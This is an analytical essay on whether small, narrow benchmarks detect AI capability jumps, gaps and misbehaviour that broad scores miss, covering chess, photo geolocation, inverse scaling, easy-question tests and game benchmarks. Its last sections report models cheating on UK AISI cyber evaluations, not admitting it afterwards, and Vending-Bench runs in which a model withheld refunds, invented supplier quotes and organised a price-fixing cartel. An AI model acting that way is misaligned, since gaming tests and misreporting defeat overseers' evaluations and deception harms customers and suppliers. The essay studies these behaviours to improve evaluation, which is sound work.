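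Across BIG-bench, the researchers found that over 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice. This is less striking than it sounds, because these are the obvious ways to mark a question with one right answer. It's more persuasive that the jumps of the LaMDA model family disappeared when the researchers switched from multiple-choice marking to a score based on the probability each model gave each option.

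Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks, models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought strict marking only partly explained the jumps, because on three tasks with written answers, scores still jumped under measures that give partial credit.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted scores against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than model size. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain level and then improved, and this threshold remained under smoother measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters even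 on a continuous measure, so a jump between two models may partly reflect a lucky training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another explanation, that larger models are better at learning a task from examples in the prompt and combine this with memory and knowledge of language.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of gains in ability as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests taking a jump more seriously if it remains when the measure, the prompt and the subset of questions are changed, and if somebody can find a mechanism that explains it.

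Strict marking is often right for someone who wants to use a model. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model whose score rises from 3% to 59% has become much more useful, even if its underlying skill improved steadily. But strict marking gives little warning of such a change. A small test can keep strict marking and give earlier warning if it also records partial progress, such as the number of digits or steps a model got right, or the probabilities that henry used to shade the land-or-water maps.

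### Chess in 2023

Researchers found all of the BIG-bench jumps by deliberately testing models of several sizes, but in September 2023 people found an ability by trying things out. Slatton (2023) had reported that GPT-4 couldn't play chess, even with long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Given only the moves so far, in the notation that chess databases use, it played at an Elo rating of around 1800, the level of a strong club player.

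Others soon ran larger tests. One user on the same thread ran 150 games between the model and the chess engine Stockfish, and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated its rating at about 1800. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher spent up to $100 on 878 games with four OpenAI models. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750. The older text-davinci-003, also a text-completion model, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games.

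The two testers got similar results for how well the new model followed the rules, but they measured it differently. The first found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal, while Acher found an illegal move in 16% of its games against Stockfish. At about 44 moves a game, a 0.3% error rate per move would put an illegal move in about 12% of games (1 − 0.997⁴⁴). As with the ten-digit sums, marking whole games makes a small error rate look large. Also, 49 of the 70 moves Acher counted as illegal were the text "1-0", which records a win for White. The model was nearly always playing Black at the time and usually losing badly, so this could count as resigning. In that case, only about 5% of the games had an illegal move.

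Broad scores were misleading about this ability, since GPT-4 did better on broad tests but worse at chess. BIG-bench did include chess. Scores on its test of tracking the state of a game had improved smoothly with model size, but no model had beaten chance on "checkmate in one". At least one OpenAI employee already knew, and had put GPT-4's rating at around 1800 without publishing any results. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had also argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 with the right prompt, at a time when videos of its illegal moves were a popular joke. So the ability was hidden from the public, in large part because elicitation was weak.

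Training data probably explains much of the rest. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Someone on Slatton's thread suspected another cause, that OpenAI had noticed a chess test a contributor had added to its public Evals repository six months earlier. If so, a small test led to the ability it measures, but nobody has confirmed this.

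*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) found a limit to the model's chess skill. Carlini took positions from real games and constructed a different series of moves leading to each one, legal but absurd. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when given the absurd history. It may have lost track of the board. Or, because it was predicting the text of a game rather than choosing moves to win, it may have continued with weak moves to match the apparently weak players.

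It's harder to say how good models are at chess now, because each leaderboard uses its own opponents and prompts, and Elo ratings are comparable only within a shared pool of players. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated o3's rating at about 758 when it reasoned only briefly. In April 2026, a leaderboard listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first among 265 models, with a rating of 1869. Results also depend on the harness. In October 2026, after an outside audit, Epoch AI changed its chess-puzzle test to prompt models to continue if they stop before submitting a move.

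### Photographs in 2025

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It could crop and enlarge parts of an image while reasoning, and within days users were uploading holiday photos and asking where they had been taken. The blogger Scott Alexander tested it on five difficult pictures. The model guessed locations very near the right spots for a bare plain by the border of Texas and New Mexico and for some rocks in Nepal, but it misjudged a close-up of a lawn. Sam Patterson, who plays the location-guessing game GeoGuessr at a high level, played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost, even though he had put false coordinates in the image files.

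Ten pictures are enough to show that the ability exists, because finding a hillside in Nepal by luck is very unlikely. They're too few to show how reliable the ability is, or whether o3 was better than Patterson. Neither test included a series of earlier models, so neither can show a jump in ability, which requires a trend to compare with. Broad scores gave more of a hint than they had for chess, since o3 had also improved on tests of reasoning about images. But it would have been hard to predict from a chart-reading score that a stranger could find out where a photo was taken, a privacy problem that people noticed at once.

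GeoBench, which is modelled on the game GeoGuessr, now measures how well models can work out where a photo was taken, so tracking progress no longer depends on people testing models with their own photos. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes GeoBench among the benchmarks it combines.

### A quiz that was too easy on arrival

A test can reveal an ability by turning out to be easy for AI models. A parent on LessWrong wanted to compare models with two children who knew *Wings of Fire*, a series of fantasy novels, very well. The parent didn't know the books well enough to write questions, and the children, who were rivals, wouldn't write them for each other, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. The parent stopped the test after 17 questions. Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro all scored close to 100%. One child did noticeably worse than the models. The other kept up with them but had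 to leave before some of the hardest questions.

The post is a joke in the form of a scientific paper, and its method has obvious flaws. A model that writes the questions is likely to know the answers, and the family used Gemini to help settle disputes. Even a score of 17 out of 17 would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as 82%. Still, the result was probably right. A reader reported the same experience with a test of knowledge about AI safety, which the reader could make hard only by asking about details so specific that the score no longer meant anything.

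A filter like the one for Humanity's Last Exam would have removed such questions, so this kind of ability is easy to overlook. Still, the ability would not have been very surprising to anyone who knew the models' scores on broad knowledge tests. The quiz revealed an ability that hadn't been measured, but it couldn't show when that ability first appeared because it had no results from older models.

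### What a single run leaves out

Published scores may understate what models can do, even on well-known tests, because they usually come from one model answering each question once. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, mostly of coding, and asked how well an ideal user could do by choosing among them.

The paper uses an "oracle", an imaginary chooser with perfect information. One version sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, which removes an average of 54% of the errors that the best single model makes. Another version collects ten answers from each of the 21 models and picks a correct one whenever there is one, which removes 82%.

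The paper's subtitle gives 82% as the share of "model performance" that benchmarks miss, but the figure is a reduction in errors. Average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 95.2%. The 82% is also an average of 16 percentages, so small gains on nearly saturated benchmarks can raise it a lot. On one set of Python exercises, a gain of only 2.6 points counts as a 100% reduction because it removes every error. If the reduction is calculated from the average error rate, which falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, it is 73%. For the first oracle, the same calculation gives 36% instead of 54%.

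The second oracle also depends on a perfect judge that costs nothing. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.75²¹). The oracle's perfect score on that benchmark, with one answer from each model, is therefore almost no evidence of ability. The programming results are more meaningful, because guessing rarely works and a user can sometimes check the answers by running them. On BigCodeBench, for example, accuracy rises from 36% to 78%. But according to the tables, collecting 210 answers costs on average about 55 times as much as using the top model once.

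Fowler and colleagues are all affiliated with Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in finding large gains from choosing well. They correct for one bias that would exaggerate those gains. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of success and try a question ten times, the luckiest will typically succeed about eight times. Estimating that model's success rate from this record would give about 80% instead of 50%. Correcting for this bias lowers the first oracle's score on BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%.

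This is good evidence that single runs understate what a careful user could get from the available models, but it doesn't show that small tests find abilities that broad ones miss, since nearly all of the benchmarks were already well known. The bias still matters for small tests, because anyone who searches hundreds of them for the biggest improvement is also picking out the luckiest result.

### How many alarms would be false

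Suppose someone follows 1,000 small benchmarks, and a new model makes a real jump on 20 of them. They test each one for a jump at the 5% level, so a benchmark with no real jump still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tests have 80% power, meaning they detect four out of five real jumps.

- Of the 20 real jumps, 16 raise an alarm (20 × 0.8).
- Of the 980 other benchmarks, 49 raise an alarm (980 × 0.05).

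Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are real. If there were only 5 real jumps, about 4 of 54 alarms would be real. Assuming 80% power is also generous for a small test. A 50-question test reaches it only when the jump is at least about 28 points, or about 20 if the tester compares the models question by question.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The strictest common rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a result counts only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 0.005% of the time. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but under these assumptions it would detect only about two of the 20 real jumps.

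The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to be chance, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most

(rank ÷ number of tests) × the share of false alarms the tester will accept

Every result up to that point raises an alarm. If the tester accepts that 10% of alarms will be false, the p-value threshold is 0.0001 for the first result on the list and 0.001 for the tenth. The threshold used earlier for residuals, three times their normal variation, is looser than these but stricter than the plain 5% test.

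A better remedy, where testers have the resources, is to write a second test. The tester takes the 65 benchmarks that showed an apparent jump, gets new questions on each subject, and tests the old and new models again. About 13 of the 16 real jumps should show up again, along with two or three of the 49 false ones.

| Rule | Real jumps found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 16 | 49 |
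| Three times the normal variation | 8 | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | Almost none |
| 5% level, then a second test | 13 | 2 or 3 |

(These are averages, for jumps just large enough to give 80% power at the 5% level.)

The second test works well because only 65 benchmarks need it. It must use new questions, because leaked questions or a wrong answer key would produce the same false jump on the old ones. The second result also gives a better estimate of the size of the gain, because the tester selected the first result for being large.

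The arithmetic assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. If the benchmarks share an LLM judge that is biased toward the new model's style, many could give false positives at once. The arithmetic also assumes that somebody counts all the tests, including unpublished ones. The chess finding is safer because several people replicated it within days using their own code and opponents.

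### Whether a narrow test has moved first

Small tests would be most valuable if a jump on one predicted a later rise in broad scores, but none of these cases shows that. The chess result came from one unusual model, and two years later *LLM CHESS* was still reporting weak play from much more capable models. o3 gained its skill with photographs and its high broad scores in the same release. WeirdML's results have grown at about the same rate as METR's, which suggests that the two rise together.

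Nobody has published a study that tests whether scores on community benchmarks rise before scores on broad ones. Finding past cases where scores on a small test rose first wouldn't be enough to show that they do. Scores rise sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, and they can't rise at all on saturated ones. With thousands of small tests, some will also have risen first by chance.

A proper study would choose its small benchmarks in advance, by subject and quality of marking, without looking at their trends. It would run the same versions of the same models on all of them, in order of release, and calculate each model's general capability from broad benchmarks only. Then it would ask whether doing unexpectedly well on the small tests predicts the developer's next model:

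next gain in capability = a + b × (last gain) + c × (average residual on the small tests) + noise

The constant a is the usual gain from one model to the next, and b allows for developers that are already speeding up or slowing down. If c is clearly above zero, the small tests contain early information that the broad scores lack. The researchers should estimate a, b and c on some developers' models and check the predictions on other developers' models.

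The study also needs to compare the community tests with small groups of questions drawn from the broad benchmarks, matched in length and difficulty. These groups might give just as much warning, in which case it would be enough for the main benchmark institutions to publish more detailed results.

The main difficulty is running enough models. If the true correlation between the residuals and the next gain is 0.3, the researchers would need about 85 pairs of successive models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few developers release more than a handful of major models a year, but many older models with downloadable weights are still available, so the researchers could start with those. The questions would have to be new, or at least unpublished when the developers trained the models.

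A smaller project could count how often small tests catch a gain early. Before each major release, a platform such as Kaggle could record the expected score on several hundred small tests, then publish every alarm along with the result of a second test. For each jump that held up, it could record whether any broad benchmark had already shown the ability and, if not, how many months passed before one did. After a year or two of releases, this would give the first estimate of how often small tests find gains first. The chess and photo stories can't provide that estimate because people remember them for having succeeded.

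## Whether narrow tests catch gaps in ability that broad scores miss

Finding a gap takes less data than finding a jump, because a tester needs only a model that fails at something it should be able to do, judging by its general scores, and not an earlier trend. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public search for such failures, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Many of its organisers worked at New York University or FAR AI, a research non-profit. Models learn by predicting human text, and the organisers suspected that getting better at this could make them worse at some things people want from them.

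### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Each entry contained at least 300 questions on one task, with results for several sizes of GPT-3. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the results weren't just a quirk of GPT-3. They also had crowd workers answer a sample of the questions to check the answer key, because anyone can make larger models look worse by swapping "true" and "false" in the key to an easy quiz. The workers agreed with the key at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

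The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds, according to McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*. The prize pool was $250,000, but no entry met the criteria for the $100,000 grand prize or any of the $20,000 second prizes. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000. The paper sorts them by probable cause:

- Memorised text overrides the instructions. In Memo Trap, the model must write a quote ending in "heavy" that begins "Absence makes the heart grow", and larger models are more likely to write "fonder".
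- Models imitate mistakes that are common in human writing, such as faulty logic.
- The question contains an easier task that a model can do by mistake.
- The prompt includes correct but misleading examples. In one task, every example of a good bet also happened to pay off, and then the model had to judge a good bet that lost.

A task called NeQA shows how the third cause works. One item says that a beagle is not a type of something, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format, so they guess and score about 50%. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs, miss the "not" and choose "dog". Suppose a model knows the underlying fact on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. When it knows the fact, it takes account of the "not" a share m of the time. Then

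accuracy = ½(1 − k) + km

A model that knows nothing scores 50% on NeQA. One that knows 80% of the facts but notices the "not" only 10% of the time scores 18%. If those figures rise to 90% and 90%, it scores 86%. As long as a model notices the "not" less than half the time, learning more facts lowers its NeQA score but raises its score on ordinary questions, so a broad average would go up.

Some of the winning tasks are less convincing. In Modus Tollens, a logic task, the right answer to every question is "Yes". Small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%. But a model that always says "Yes" would get full marks without doing any logic, so although the large models were wrong, the small ones may never have had the ability the large ones appeared to lose.

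### Trends that reversed

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google soon ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again in the largest model, and on the last they rose throughout. This fits the NeQA formula, in which a medium-sized model has learned the facts and a large one has also learned to take the "not" into account.

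Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four remaining trends flat or U-shaped. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered nearly every Modus Tollens question correctly.

The tasks still weren't solved, though. On several of them, the largest PaLM was no better than the smallest, and on NeQA the best result was close to chance. Most users also don't put worked examples in their prompts. GPT-4 later did very well on Modus Tollens, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The trend went the other way on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, where models improved up to a certain size and then got worse, probably because they had become better at following instructions of any kind.

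The contest's models covered a 100,000-fold range of training compute, but seven of the eleven trends changed when compute increased by another factor of five. A test that finds a failure in today's models is therefore poor evidence of whether next year's models will have it, even if the failure has worsened in every measurement so far.

### Easy questions that strong models miss

Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of easy questions from November 2026, tests much stronger models. Its prompts come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. More than half the prompts include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

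The measure of consistency on which the top five models averaged only about 86% is a strict one. Kelly and colleagues took six answers to each prompt and calculated the chance that four drawn at random would all be right. With c right answers out of six, that chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. They multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, its ordinary accuracy is 96%, but its strict score for that family is only a third (5/15).

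The paper presents the shortfall as a lack of reliability, which is only partly right for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It would get at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%, so it usually gets a prompt right every time or wrong every time. Its remaining failures look more like small, fixed gaps in ability than inconsistency. The paper also uses a generous standard, counting a model as able to solve a family if it gets any of the four prompts right even once. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model missed every time.

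Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed 84% of the time. Longer reasoning didn't help much with these perception errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks and by 3 points on vision.

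The test also revealed a later form of the Memo Trap failure. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle even though a key detail had been changed, or accepted a false premise. These made up less than 1% of all answers, so the problem has become much rarer, but it has lasted longer than most of the trends in the prize.

Broad scores would not have revealed how much models differ on Humanity's First Exam. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), but the two models in each pair did not have close scores on the exam.

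| Models tied on the index | Right on a single try | Strict family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

In each pair, the Claude model gave at least twice as many wrong answers as the model that matched it on the index. It also refused a few prompts, which the paper counts as failures. This fits the weakness in vision that Burnham noticed in earlier Claude models, though both Claude models also did worse on maths and symbol tasks.

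Part of the difference might come from how Google chose the questions. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven older models got it wrong: three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A mistake that only OpenAI's models make had fewer chances to get into the test, which could raise GPT-6 Astra's score. This selection method wouldn't explain why Gemini 4 Argon did so much better than Claude Fable 5.1.

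### Do tests built from known errors exaggerate weakness?

An obvious objection to Humanity's First Exam is that Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong and then reported that models get them wrong. They acknowledge that their prompts aren't a fair sample of everyday questions, but reply that they set out to measure a model's floor, meaning how well it does where it is weakest, while most benchmarks measure its ceiling.

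Chance errors during question selection don't explain all of the failures. An original question was kept if at least one of 20 answers was wrong (four from each of five models). If models gave random wrong answers 1% of the time, about 18% of the questions they could normally answer would pass that filter (1 − 0.99²⁰). Errors like these would mostly disappear on a retest. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions had been collected, and they often failed on the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and had little trouble with the other three. Luck doesn't explain that pattern, but a mistake in the answer key could, though this family had passed a manual check.

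A stronger version of this objection is that nobody can convert the score into a rate of failure in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of these prompts wrong. That adds about two errors per 1,000 questions if one in ten of a user's questions is like them, but about two per 100,000 if only one in 1,000 is. Calling the score a floor doesn't solve this, and it also overstates what the score shows, because a more determined search would presumably find questions on which the same models do worse. The score is better suited to comparing models or finding out what kinds of mistakes they make.

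The comparison with people also needs care. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other tools, and only questions that at least three of them solved were kept. Even on those questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, lower than the single-try score of each of the top 12 models on the full test. Nobody asked people to answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for the strict measure. A person who made independent errors at that rate would have about a 21% chance (0.908¹⁶) of getting 16 answers in a row right.

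The test's best evidence of a real gap is that different things are hard for people and models. Across the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on maths and symbols, and models did the reverse. People's errors look like carelessness, but models have trouble seeing things that most people see at a glance.

After the human test, 251 question families remained, and a further audit removed 115 of them, nearly half, for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or marking problems. Hobbyists who collect model failures can learn from this, because these were a large company's supposedly simple questions, and few people who post a funny failure online check it nearly as carefully.

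### Questions that ordinary marking can't ask

Broad tests miss some gaps because of how they mark answers. A factual quiz normally has one right answer per question, so a model that knows it gets full marks even if good sources disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test designed to look for gaps of this kind. The researchers work at Tsinghua University, the University of Warwick and a laboratory of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that develops its own models.

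The researchers' software searched little-read web pages for documents that contradict each other about a fact, and turned the contradictions into 1,094 questions. For example, two local histories might give different dates for a bridge's opening. The researchers checked the accounts against the original documents and authoritative public websites, and human annotators then reviewed them. Models had to answer from memory.

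The best of the 32 models in *Blind Men and the Elephant* recalled both accounts on 52.4% of the questions. On nearly all the others, it recalled only one, which an ordinary quiz would usually have marked right. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did better, but neither size nor longer reasoning closed the gap. Models tended to recall the account that appears more often online, which isn't always the more accurate one.

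This gap matters less if a model can search the web, since it might then find both accounts, but it would still have to mention them. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute. Turning on reasoning hurt more than it helped, although it had helped with recall on ElephantBench. Perhaps reasoning helps a model find facts but also makes it more likely to settle on a single answer.

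Broad tests also cover ordinary office work badly. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate the organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A dozen or so tasks can't show how large this gap is, and staff may mark strictly when judging whether a machine can do their jobs. But an employer would care about this comparison, which the index couldn't have provided.

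### Learning from practice

Most benchmarks also give a model no chance to improve with practice. EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game test, lets a model play the same segment of a game ten times, taking notes as it goes. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. A model's score, out of 21 objectives, comes from the better of its last two games.

Models showed little sign of learning at the launch in July 2026. Their main problem was a penalty called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert took about 0.6 fatigue a round and random play about 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds in a day as the expert. They also kept choosing similar decks instead of using the practice games to try others. Epoch AI reported at the time that an experienced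 player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more.

Some of this weakness came from the test itself. An outside audit praised the game but found that the setup for notes and memory held the models back. GPT-5.5's score later rose by 13 percentage points when the software condensed its history more often, but Claude Fable 5 did worse with the same change, so using a single setting for every model would have made one of the two look weaker than it was.

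To separate learning from skill, Epoch AI also had each model play only two games and subtracted that score from its score after ten. In July the difference was around zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one set-up, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou then named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. The human comparison comes from 13 paid players, whose gains may be a little inflated because they knew that their first games didn't count.

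EBR-bench revealed a real gap that a high general score had missed. Epoch AI kept running the test on new models and found that the gap had largely closed about five months later, so the July report is now out of date on this point.

### How quickly a gap can close

ARC-AGI-3 is a more dramatic case, though it isn't a community benchmark, because it comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit whose tests the large developers report. The test puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by acting. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the company's new model.

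In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100%, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, which is still a very large rise in eight months. The standard score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, though the 100% is a better guide to what it can do.

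Better note-taking may be part of the explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans, and chose which notes to carry forward. Poor notes were one of the things that limited models' performance on EBR-bench in July, so better note-taking could have helped on both tests.

Models have improved just as quickly at other games. In about six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its easiest setting. At the hardest setting they win at most 20%, according to Epoch AI, so the test can still measure progress. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, by derekjames, describes a one-person test that ended with Claude Opus 5 solving the whole dungeon. The model took 76 turns, seven of them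 wasted on a puzzle with a magnifying glass, while a perfect player needs 48. Solving the dungeon no longer separates the best models, but counting turns will keep it useful for a while longer.

A gap can also close before developers have seen the test. On the vision families in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 30.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 62.4%. Anthropic released both models before Google published the exam, so it can't have trained them on the published questions. Anthropic may have worked on vision in general, or vision may have improved along with the model's other abilities. A failure reported by a small test therefore needs a date and the exact model name, and is worth rechecking after the next release.

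## Whether narrow tests catch misbehaviour that standard evaluations miss

A model's general capability is a fair guide to which tasks it can do, but may be a poor guide to how it will behave. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether benchmarks described as safety tests measure anything other than ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with results marked so that higher always meant safer.

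| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

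The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed ability at least as closely as another test of ability would. A developer could raise both scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. But more capable models scored worse on sycophancy, as they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this correlation of −0.67 is about −0.4 to −0.8, so it is clearly negative, though its size is uncertain.

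Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference might arise because ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure tendencies. They also warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring. For example, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) had a correlation with accuracy of 0.20 on one common measure and 0.96 on another.

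The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now very old, and developers have had two years to train against sycophancy, so that correlation may well have changed. But a tendency still needs its own test if it can increase with ability, decrease with it or be unrelated to it.

### Cheating in the UK's cyber tests

More recently, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills. These tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while keeping to set rules. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a language model read the full record of each attempt and flag any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. The counts are lower bounds because this monitor can miss some shortcuts.

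All five models tried to cheat in some of their 475 runs each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a developer's training matter a lot.

The numbers fit that explanation. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. But the OpenAI models as a group cheated about 4 percentage points more often than the two Anthropic models, which is unlikely to be chance if the runs are independent. Five models from two developers are too few to rule out a link with capability.

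When AISI also asked the models about what they had done, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating either. A set-up mistake made one task impossible to solve, and a model tried to cheat on it so persistently that it set off a security alert.

AISI found all of this in tests of ability, so standard evaluations can contain plenty of evidence of misbehaviour. Their scores don't show it, and a successful cheat is even scored as skill, so somebody has to read the records to find it. AISI reviews them by hand before publishing a capability result. It also mentions that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, the organisation that measures time horizons.

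### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench also started as a test of ability. According to Andon Labs' own page, a model in the current version still starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with or pay one another, but each is scored individually.

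Neither the score nor the instructions reward honesty. The prompt tells the model that only its balance at the end of the year counts, and the early 2026 wording told it to do whatever it took.

Andon Labs also works with Anthropic. The two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). This partnership gives Andon Labs some reason to judge Claude models leniently, but its reports on them have mostly been unflattering.

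Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000 on the test, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. Some of that money came from refunds it never paid to customers. In its review of the year, the model wrote that "refund avoidance" had saved it hundreds of dollars, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a news report on the test. It also told a supplier that other distributors were quoting far lower prices. Andon Labs found that those quotes were made up, Inc. reports.

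In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short. Many human shopkeepers would also raise their prices in that situation.

According to Claude World, Andon Labs wasn't especially worried at the time, because this was a simulation. It was more concerned that developers, who used to train models mainly to be helpful assistants, now increasingly reward them for reaching goals.

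### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than the earlier models. Andon Labs found no instances of the lying or power-seeking it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less.

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 paid. Honesty may have contributed to that, since invented quotes can bring prices down.

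The model did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. The company guesses that very long reasoning filled the model's memory and forced it to condense its history more often, so it forgot more. Forgetting of this kind is a problem of ability rather than ethics.

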